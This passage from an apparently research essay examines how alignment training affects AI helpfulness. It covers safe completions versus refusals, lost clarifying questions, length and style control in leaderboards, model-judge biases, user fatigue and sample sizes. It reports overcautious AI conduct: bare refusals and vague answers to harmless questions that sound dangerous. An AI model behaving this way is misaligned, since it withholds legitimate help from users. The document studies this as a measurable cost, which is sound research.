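A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward even when it is safe, but adding an explanation and a safe alternative can increase the reward because $h$ includes indirect help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a related method that keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

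Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, some of them harmless. They rated the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The other 17% were ties, too few to change which model was ahead. The reviewers also rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, versus 87% of the other model's. GPT-5 beat o3 by a similar margin, 56% to 32%, but those two models differ in many other ways.

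Most of the improvement was on malicious requests. In a larger test with about 9,000 prompts, a model graded the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. Safe completions raised the score by more than a point on malicious requests, but only slightly on harmless ones and on those that could be either. A large gain on malicious requests is easy to get on this scale, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. Both models had also been through safety training, so the experiment shows which kind reduces helpfulness less, but not how much either reduces it compared with no safety training.

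Small errors in the safety score could even teach a model to be vague about harmless subjects that sound dangerous. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question about locks has a helpfulness score of 1 and a vaguer answer has 0.7. If both get a safety score of 1, the full answer gets the higher reward. But if the full answer is mistakenly given a safety score of 0.6, it gets a reward of 0.6 and the vaguer answer gets 0.7, so training favors the vaguer answer.

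OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives some sign of this, describing the trained models as "more conservative about potentially unsafe content even when they do comply". OpenAI means this as a benefit, and for dangerous requests it is one. When asked the firework question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, recommended the manufacturer's data sheet and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. That may well be the right policy, since the information could help someone build a bomb, but a licensed technician preparing a display would have learned more from o3.

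## Helpfulness in conversation: questions that models stop asking

Sometimes the most helpful reply is a question, as when users in the medical study by Bean and colleagues left out important symptoms. A test that scores one answer to one complete prompt can't detect when a model fails to ask a question it should have asked.

### Common ground

Linguists use the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share. Speakers build it with moves called grounding acts. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counts three of them. Speakers ask for clarification to check what the other person meant, ask follow-up questions to learn more about something they have already understood, and give acknowledgements, such as "I see", to show that they understand.

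In one online English lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, something like a president or a mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" This question was a clarification, and it also taught the student the usual term. Given the same conversation to continue, GPT-3.5 replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class was a big responsibility. It didn't ask a follow-up question, such as what the leader has to do.

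### Why rewarding the next reply discourages questions

Suppose someone asks how to get a copy of a birth certificate in Georgia. Of the people who send this message, 70% mean the US state and 30% mean the country. The right answer is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. If the model first asks which Georgia they mean, it then answers correctly, but the extra time and trouble reduce the value to 0.9.

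| First reply | Value of that reply alone | Value by the end of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the US state | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Asks which Georgia | 0 | 0.9 |

Asking is better for users, but training that rewards only the first reply favors the guess. The second column also assumes that users never recover from a wrong guess. If they notice the mistake and correct it, a wrong guess costs them some smaller amount $w$. With a probability $p$ that the guess is right and a cost $c$ for the question, asking is better only when

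$$(1-p)\,w > c.$$

In the Georgia example, asking is better than guessing only if $w$ is more than a third. $w$ may be lower than that when the wrong answer is only one sentence long, and then the model should guess. An answer that covers both Georgias might be better still, though this gets unwieldy when a request has many possible meanings.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data has this bias. Raters usually compare candidate replies without seeing how the conversation would continue, so they can easily prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant over a clarifying question. For example, a rater who assumes that "Georgia" means the US state will see no reason to ask which Georgia the user meant, and will consider an answer about the state perfect.

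*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gave code, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply first asked about the user's preferences. A model judge rated the first reply more helpful. The second reply scored much higher on a measure that took the next few turns into account, and its questions led to code that passed every test.

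### What preference optimization did in 2023

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative based on the same conversation history. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in both versions.

The model's replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. This is the average of 64% for follow-up questions, 83% for acknowledgements and 85% for clarifications. In the English lessons, however, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did (11.6% of messages compared with 12.0%).

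GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and comparing a model with people doesn't show which training step caused the gap between them. To find out which step did, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with SFT and then DPO, and tested it on the emotional support conversations. They also tested Llama 7B models that had been trained with SFT followed by either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. The table shows how often each model's replies contained each act. The numbers in parentheses are Cohen's kappa, which here measures how closely the model matched people in where it used the act.

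| | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

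The paper's conclusion that preference optimization reduces grounding holds for follow-up questions, which became 20% to 26% rarer in all three comparisons. But the Mistral model acknowledged people more often after DPO, and its total rate of grounding acts rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. Clarifications also became slightly more common in two of the three comparisons, though they were too rare for this to mean much.

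Agreement with people fell for every act in every comparison. For Mistral, each drop is well within the margin of error, so the trend during training is better evidence. Over ten checkpoints, agreement declined as DPO went on (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89) but showed no trend during SFT. But all ten checkpoints came from a single run. DPO also started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement, and that high agreement may have been partly luck, so some decline was likely anyway.

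Lower agreement isn't necessarily worse, either. Two human counselors given the same conversation agreed only moderately about when to ask a follow-up question, and nobody asked the people seeking support which replies helped them.

The preference data are a plausible cause. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for Mistral's DPO, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two answers of a pair, an answer with a question won about 42% of the time against one without. Under the amplification formula with $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of that size would cut the odds of asking by a factor of about 30 at the training optimum. Follow-up questions fell by only a fifth, so training must have stopped far short of that optimum or penalized questions less in this kind of conversation.

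Shaikh and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its replies to 42%, far above the human rate, but its agreement with people about when to ask them reached only 0.26.

### How often newer models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations with OpenAI models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users did so in 6%, which the paper summarizes as models clarifying a third as often as humans. But users and assistants have different jobs, and in a set of conversations where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. The models answered more than the user had asked in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

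How often a model asks for clarification depends heavily on the request. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguous questions but typically answer them more than 95% of the time, with Claude models the most likely to ask. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), simulated users began with obviously incomplete requests, such as wanting the population of a city without naming it, and 40.7% of the assistants' turns were requests for clarification.

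*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of incomplete requests, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user might ask how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and mention only in later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Other tasks included programming, database queries and summaries.

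Fifteen models did 39% worse on average when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instructions didn't remove any important information, since models given all the pieces together in a bulleted list kept 95% of their performance. The best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled.

The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their mistaken answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the full instruction and 59% when the user gave the information over several turns. Having the user restate everything at the end raised the score only to 77%, presumably because the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation.

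According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33% in models from GPT-5 onward. Because the user in the test reveals one detail per turn, the test can't reward a model for asking about everything at once. It also compares two ways of presenting a task to models that are already trained, so it can't show whether alignment training caused the drop.

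The drop doesn't seem to come from a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask when information was missing. Supervised fine-tuning alone made the models wait too long to answer. A second stage then trained each model to match the answers it gave when it had all the information at once. On school mathematics, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. Chen and colleagues think ordinary post-training reinforces the habit of answering too early, but their results show only that training can remove the habit.

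### Rewards that look further ahead

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether rewarding a single reply is the problem. They started with models that always asked a clarifying question about factual queries, then used DPO to improve the questions. In one version, an ordinary reward model ranked the candidate questions. In the other, a simulated user replied to each question, and the ranking depended on whether the model then gave the answer the user wanted. Both versions generated the candidate questions in the same way. The scores are F1, which combines the share of expected answers that the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

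| | Before DPO | Reward for the question alone | Reward for the outcome one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead helped all three models, while the ordinary reward had little effect on two of them. But the look-ahead reward also had access to the expected answers, so the gains may not come from looking ahead alone. Because these models always asked a question, the comparison shows which reward leads to better questions but doesn't test whether either reward makes a model stop asking.

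CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. For a candidate reply $m$, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average score of the conversations that result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length},\, 1) + \text{interactivity} \,\big|\, m\,\big].$$

The length term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes conversations that take a lot of reading and writing. A model judge scores interactivity. In one document-editing experiment, looking ahead to later turns gave better results than applying the same kind of reward to the immediate reply.

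Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with the help of an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the ordinary model and finished 10.4% sooner.

CollabLLM also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the ordinary model. But it answered 72.3% of clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the ordinary model. If fewer than about a third of a user's questions are ambiguous, CollabLLM adds more needless questions than useful ones.

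### Do users want to be questioned?

People come to an assistant for answers, and badly timed questions can annoy them. One person who used the prompted model in the CollabLLM study complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", and people took about 6% longer with it than with the ordinary model. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an untrained assistant asked questions in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% when it never asked, so asking questions did not make it more accurate.

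In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. The questions made people more satisfied and made them feel better understood. They also led people to spend less time checking the answers and to accept more of them unchanged, including ones that broke requirements they had stated. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a question helped.

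Counting questions isn't enough either, because someone has to decide which requests need one. *Navigating Rifts* bases its benchmark on a model's forecast of how the user would continue the conversation. The benchmark labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though many people would be happy with a list of common causes. The models tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from chance, but flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the low score.

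A better measure would compare what happens when the assistant asks with what happens when it answers. For a request $x$, the benefit of asking is

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid x, \text{ask}] - \mathbb{E}[V \mid x, \text{answer}],$$

where $V$ is the user's success at the end minus the cost of their time and effort. Researchers could estimate it by randomly assigning people with the same request to an assistant that asks first or one that answers first, then checking whether they got what they needed.

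Some benchmarks already approximate this with simulated users. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) scores a conversation by its accuracy minus a penalty for each question and each word. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also penalizes long conversations. In its results, the reasoning model K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user wanted but got a strongly negative score because it took so many turns.

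Applying this measure to checkpoints from before and after preference optimization would show whether the lost questions mattered. DPO improved Mistral's conversations if the model stopped asking follow-up questions mainly where $G(x)$ was negative, but if it stopped where $G(x)$ was positive, people seeking support got less help than they would have from the SFT model.

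## Telling a loss from a mere difference

Whether Mistral's missing follow-up questions did any harm depends on who was asking for support and what they needed. The same is true of every other change in a model's answers. A change is a loss if it leaves particular readers worse off for a particular purpose. For readers $R$ with purpose $T$,

$$\text{Loss}(R,T) = \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{before}} \mid R,T] - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{after}} \mid R,T],$$

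where $V$ is how well the answer serves the reader, minus the time and effort it takes to read. One change can be a loss for some people and a gain for others. Suppose a model used to give the maximum dose of a painkiller in one line and now adds a paragraph about alcohol. A nurse who needs the number loses ten seconds, but a patient with a hangover may learn something important.

A style profile can't establish a loss, because it measures texts, not their effect on readers. Readers may even favor answers that have features critics dislike. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes between pairs of French answers on the French government's site compar:IA. Answers with more bold type and more varied vocabulary tended to win, even after adjusting for which models wrote them.

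A preference score shows only which answer readers liked. The medical study *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were longer and that models with higher preference ratings tended to do worse on safety. A change that readers like could therefore make the advice less safe for patients.

### From votes to ratings

Most model rankings based on votes use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many paired choices into one rating $R$ per model. It finds the ratings that best fit the votes, assuming that

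$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. Developers use the formula behind these percentages to train reward models, but on a different scale and with a score for each answer instead of a rating for each model.

Leaderboard ratings are relative, so if every model became harder to read by the same amount, no rating would change. To detect a decline, researchers have to keep the old model in the comparison. A single rating also can't show when novices prefer one model and experts prefer the other.

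Ratings based on comparisons can also hide the fact that both answers are bad, as in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten AI agents each turned the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant, and people compared the results with each other and with NVIDIA's own finished version. Voters chose "both are bad" in 129 of the first round's 1,291 accepted votes. The rating formula counted each of these as a tie, the same as a tie between two excellent answers.

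### Adjusting for length and formatting

In the first round of that study, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Length control estimates how much of a model's lead goes with writing longer answers. It adds a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, which in terms of log-odds becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta + \gamma\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}.$$

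Here $\theta$ is A's advantage when the answers are equally long, $\ell$ is an answer's length, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters seem to give to length. Style control adds similar terms for headers, lists and bold type.

Suppose people compare a new model with an old one 1,000 times.

| New model's answer | Comparisons | New model wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long as the old model's | 800 | 528 | 66% |
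| Half as long | 200 | 72 | 36% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The length difference in the formula is $+1/3$ when the new answer is twice as long and $-1/3$ when it is half as long. The log-odds of the two win rates are 0.663 and $-0.575$, so

$$\theta + \tfrac{\gamma}{3} = 0.663, \qquad \theta - \tfrac{\gamma}{3} = -0.575.$$

Adding the equations gives $\theta = 0.044$, and subtracting them gives $\gamma = 1.86$. When the two answers are equally long, only $\theta$ remains, and log-odds of 0.044 correspond to a win rate of 51%. Almost all of the new model's lead was associated with its more often writing the longer answer.

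The calculation depends on the 200 comparisons in which the new model wrote less. If its answers had always been twice as long, no amount of data from these two models could have separated its quality from its length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports a case where two models' answer lengths overlapped by only 2.2%, too little to match answers by length. Leaderboards avoid this problem by estimating one $\gamma$ from the votes on all their models, but that assumes voters value length equally whichever model wrote the answer.

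In the second round of the RSI Arena study, a similar lead disappeared after style control. NVIDIA's version had a raw rating of 1,134, and the model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1,041, which implies that NVIDIA's would win about 63% of the time. With style control, the ratings were 1,054 and 1,061, which lowers that to about 49%. But the estimated style weights weren't very stable. Between rounds, the weight on length rose from 0.17 to 0.39 and the weight on bold type fell from 0.22 to about zero, though the margins of error overlapped.

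Length control became common in 2024 through AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could distort the results. When they told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Adjusting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

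The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But human voters also tend to choose longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the judge's bias toward longer answers is gone.

Later in 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) applied the same idea to the human votes and added terms for formatting. In the adjusted rankings, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, and compar:IA also controls for style by default.

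### When the extra length is useful

A length-adjusted score estimates which model people would choose if the answers were equally long, but real users read the answers as they are. If an answer is longer because it has a warning the reader needed, length control can remove the credit for that warning. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested this by asking models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The detailed answers contained more information by the study's measure and won more often.

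One model in the RSI Arena study shows how hard it is to separate quality from length. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens in the first round, and it came last even after style control raised its rating by 91 points. DeepSeek then trained it further using the voters' feedback, and its median answer grew to 508 tokens. With style control, its rating went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's version to 35 below. If its answers had only become longer, perfect style control would have left that gap unchanged. The new answers were probably better as well as longer, perhaps partly because they had room for more information.

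Style control can change rankings greatly. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusted rankings agreed no better with independent tests of capability. Across 38 models, the raw ranking's correlation with a broad capability index was 0.72, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The difference between the first two was well within the margin of error. A capability index doesn't measure clarity, so these correlations don't show which ranking is the better guide to communication. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both, so that readers can see how much a result depends on the adjustment.

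Length control can also hide the loss a researcher is looking for. If training makes a model repeat itself and readers dislike the repetition, the regression will attribute their dislike to length, and the adjusted rating will leave it out. The raw score is more relevant to a complaint about padding.

Some of the length that training adds seems unnecessary. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compared ways of shortening answers during reinforcement learning. Their method gave a bonus for brevity only to answers that scored above average for their prompt. Outputs were about 30% shorter than after ordinary training, and the models kept 98% to 102% of the improvement in benchmark scores. Two methods that put length directly into the reward kept only 68% to 76%. These lengths include the models' reasoning, so the result doesn't show that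 a reader could skip 30% of the final answer.

A more direct test would use three versions of a long answer: the original, a half-length edit that keeps all the facts, and an equally short edit that drops half the facts. If readers do as well with the first edit as with the original, the extra words were padding. If they do worse with the second edit than with the first, the missing facts mattered.

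### Faults of model judges

Many comparisons in this field rely on model judges because asking people is slow and expensive. These judges tend to favor their own prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges did this, even those whose answers generally ranked near the bottom.

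Because every judge ranked the same answers, differences in quality can't explain the gap. The gap needn't reflect favoritism toward particular writers, since a model that writes cautious answers may rate anyone's cautious answers highly. But it can still bias a before-and-after comparison if the judge resembles one of the two models. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges rated predictable text more highly than people did. If that is generally true, training that makes prose more predictable will raise its scores from model judges whether or not readers benefit.

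Some judges reward length even when the content is useless. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions.

Verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) used a model judge to compare 2,961 pairs of spoken descriptions of lecture slides for blind and low-vision students. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and its preference switched with the order in 14.7% of them. A study that showed each pair only once would count the judge's choices on those pairs as real preferences.

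The most serious fault of language models as judges of prose may be that they fail to recognize expert writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* removed a section from well-regarded research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write replacements of similar length. When the same two models judged the results, they preferred the model-written section to the human one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they scored the sections against a list of criteria written by a model, the model-written section scored higher every time.

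The criteria help explain this result. They were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, which rewarded sections for restating the whole paper. The human authors lost points for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere. The researchers then revised the instructions for writing the criteria until human sections scored higher, and the new criteria rewarded selection and concision. In a small blind test on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred a model trained on the revised criteria to its starting version 16 to 2.

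But in the original test, no readers compared the human sections with the models', so the conclusion that the judges were wrong depends on the assumption that expert writing is better, which isn't always true. In one example from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), three readers with training in creative writing all thought that a fine-tuned model had imitated Junot Díaz's style better than a trained human writer had.

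*LitReview Arena* (2026) compares a model judge's ratings of literature reviews with those of experts. The experts ranked human drafts first, but the judge rated the human drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap implies odds of about 280,000 to 1 in favor of GPT-5.2. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts about whether a review covered the right papers, but it was much less reliable on structure and on whether the evidence supported the claims.

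Model judges can do better when both texts come from models. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 experts each compared two AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, but two experts who saw the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. Because the study used just ten pairs of reports, this is weak evidence that the judge was better than a typical expert. The disagreement between experts also shows that they are an imperfect standard too.

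Researchers can reduce some of these problems by showing each pair in both orders and choosing a judge unrelated to either model. Neither step corrects a preference that all judges share, such as one for exhaustive coverage, which researchers can detect only by comparing the judges' choices with those of readers.

### Which readers should decide

Crowd workers, who are recruited online to do short tasks for pay, may judge writing quite differently from experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowd and expert ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For consistency, agreement with the experts was −0.35 for the crowd and 0.65 for a model judge, Gemma 3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The crowd also barely distinguished between the four criteria, so their ratings may have reflected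 a general impression.

Part of the disagreement was about how strictly to grade. The experts gave mostly high scores for consistency, while the crowd's scores were more spread out. On fluency, the crowd and both model judges disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. A study that reports only "human ratings" of fluency could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on whether it hired experts or crowd workers.

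How researchers ask experts to judge quality matters too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then had practicing lawyers assess them. When lawyers compared two documents directly, they favored the intended better one 67% of the time. When they scored documents against detailed criteria, the scores favored the intended better one only 54% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long. Direct comparison seems better at detecting a difference in quality, but it doesn't identify what readers lost.

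Under the definition of a loss, the right judges are the people the answer is meant for, so neither crowd workers nor experts qualify by default. In Psychias and Gao's study, four blind and low-vision raters compared the descriptions and didn't always prefer the versions that complied with accessibility rules, especially when it came to length. An accessibility expert might have approved a change that these listeners found worse.

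Public leaderboards come closer to real use than paid rating tasks, since visitors can ask their own questions. But a visitor may be testing the models out of curiosity and never act on the answer. The voters in the RSI Arena study included people at an AI research conference, who aren't typical users. Huang and colleagues discarded nearly a quarter of the first round's votes, some because the voter hadn't had time to read both answers. To measure a loss to actual users, researchers need to give the answers to people who need them, then test their comprehension or check their task results.

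### Did the models get worse, or did people get tired of them?

In July 2026, an OpenAI employee posted another explanation for the complaints, that heavy use makes a model's mannerisms grating. If so, complaints could increase even if the prose stayed the same.

The strongest argument that nothing got worse is that readers tire of phrases they see often. Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of a model's answers. Someone who reads two answers a week will see it about five times a year, while someone who reads 40 a day will see it about twice a day. The people who complain publicly about AI prose are probably closer to the second group. Juzek and Ward's raters may also have already tired of "delve" and "nuanced".

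*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users identify AI text accurately. They described it as over-explained, too evenly formatted, and so "safe" that it bored them. Yet people who dislike AI writing in general may still like it when they don't know that's what they are reading. In Miletić and Falk's study, the researchers who rated the AI-polished passages clearer also mostly expressed negative attitudes towards AI writing.

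Fatigue can't explain everything. Boredom with chatbots probably didn't cause the extra errors that judges made in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, and mentions of goblins did become more common. Fatigue can also add to a decline, because people tire sooner of a phrase that training has made more common. Irritation is a real loss for someone who has to read a model's prose all day, even if a newcomer would enjoy the same answer.

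Researchers could separate fatigue from decline by showing old and new outputs to heavy users and newcomers without saying which is which. If newcomers also prefer the old outputs, the new model is probably worse, at least for them. If only heavy users prefer the old ones, fatigue is a plausible explanation. But heavy users tend to know more about the subject and ask harder questions, so they may notice faults that newcomers miss.

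A better design would randomly assign people to become heavy users. Researchers would recruit people who rarely use chatbots, then have one group use the old model every day for a month, another use the new model, and a third use neither. All three groups would then compare fresh answers from both models.

| Group | If people only get tired | If the new model is only worse |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot for the month | No preference | Prefer the old model |
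| A month with the old model | Prefer the new model | Prefer the old model |
| A month with the new model | Prefer the old model | Prefer the old model |

The middle row is the most informative, because fatigue and decline predict opposite results. People might also grow fonder of a style as they get used to it, in which case each group would prefer the model it had used. If the models share a mannerism, people may tire of both equally, so besides asking which model people prefer, the researchers would need to have them rate each one separately at the start and end of the month.

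The test would be difficult to keep blind because people who have used a model for a month may recognize it. The researchers should ask participants to guess which model wrote each answer, then check whether those who guessed wrong have the same preferences. They should avoid questions about recent events, which would reveal the older model, and use the same system prompt and reasoning effort for both models. Measuring comprehension and task results would also help, because being tired of a phrase should affect how much people like an answer more than how well they understand it. To test a claim about alignment training, the researchers should compare matched checkpoints instead of successive releases.

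No one appears to have published such a study. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used part of the design, asking 28 expert writers and 131 ordinary readers to compare human and AI excerpts with the same content. It didn't tell them whether a person or a model wrote each excerpt, since knowing can bias readers. But it grouped readers by expertise rather than by how much AI text they had read, and it compared models with people rather than old models with new ones. Running the full test on a commercial model would require collecting the old model's answers before the company retires it.

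## How much evidence a claimed loss needs

A researcher who has saved the old model's answers still has to decide how many comparisons to collect. Suppose readers prefer the old model's answers to the new one's 54% of the time. Preference is an imperfect measure of loss, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

### One test from start to finish

Both models answer each prompt, and one reader picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The reader cannot declare a tie.

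Even if readers had no preference, the old model's share of $n$ votes would vary around 50% by chance. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n}$. Testing at the 5% level means calling a result significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens 5% of the time when there is no preference. Power is the chance of a significant result when the preference is real. For 80% power, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors past the threshold. Setting the 4-point gap equal to the sum of these two distances gives

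$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46}}{0.54 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}220.$$

With 1,220 prompts, the old model needs about 52.8% of the votes for a significant result. With 300 prompts, the number Yoon and colleagues had in each language, it needs 55.7%. A study of that size would detect the 54% preference only 28% of the time, and whenever it did, it would overestimate the preference.

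Halving a preference's distance from 50% quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. Detecting a 54% preference takes about 1,220 prompts, so detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900. Ties don't count toward these totals, so if 30% of comparisons are ties, getting 1,220 votes with a winner takes about 1,750 comparisons.

### Several votes on the same prompt

Good prompts are hard to write, so researchers often collect several comparisons for each one. These aren't independent. If one reader prefers the old model's answer about a parking fine, the next reader probably will too. With $m$ comparisons per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of

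$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With five comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the test needs about 2,690 comparisons on 540 prompts. That is less than half as many prompts as with one comparison per prompt, but more than twice as much reading. Each additional reader per prompt reduces the number of prompts by less, and the test needs at least about 370 prompts however many readers there are.

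A researcher who treated such votes as independent would calculate a standard error about a third too small. The test would then report a preference 19% of the time when readers had none, instead of 5%. Clustering the standard errors by prompt corrects this by accounting for the overlap between votes on the same prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this correction to benchmark results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled, so the test was as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in many languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

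### Pairing the two models' scores

Preference votes are paired automatically, because the reader sees two answers to the same prompt. With comprehension scores, differences in question difficulty add noise if each model answers different questions. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions, subtracting one score from the other for each question, and calculating the standard error from those differences.

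In Miller's example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. Without pairing the scores by question, it would take about 1,450 questions for each model. Reader studies can pair answers by prompt but usually not by reader, since anyone who has read one answer already knows most of what the other contains.

Sampling more answers from each model also helps, up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would only reduce it to about 6.6, because the result still depends on which questions were chosen.

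### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a model judge replaces the readers and picks the answer they would prefer 80% of the time. It correctly chooses the old model in 80% of the 54% of cases where readers prefer it, and wrongly chooses it in 20% of the other 46%:

$$0.54 \times 0.8 + 0.46 \times 0.2 = 0.524.$$

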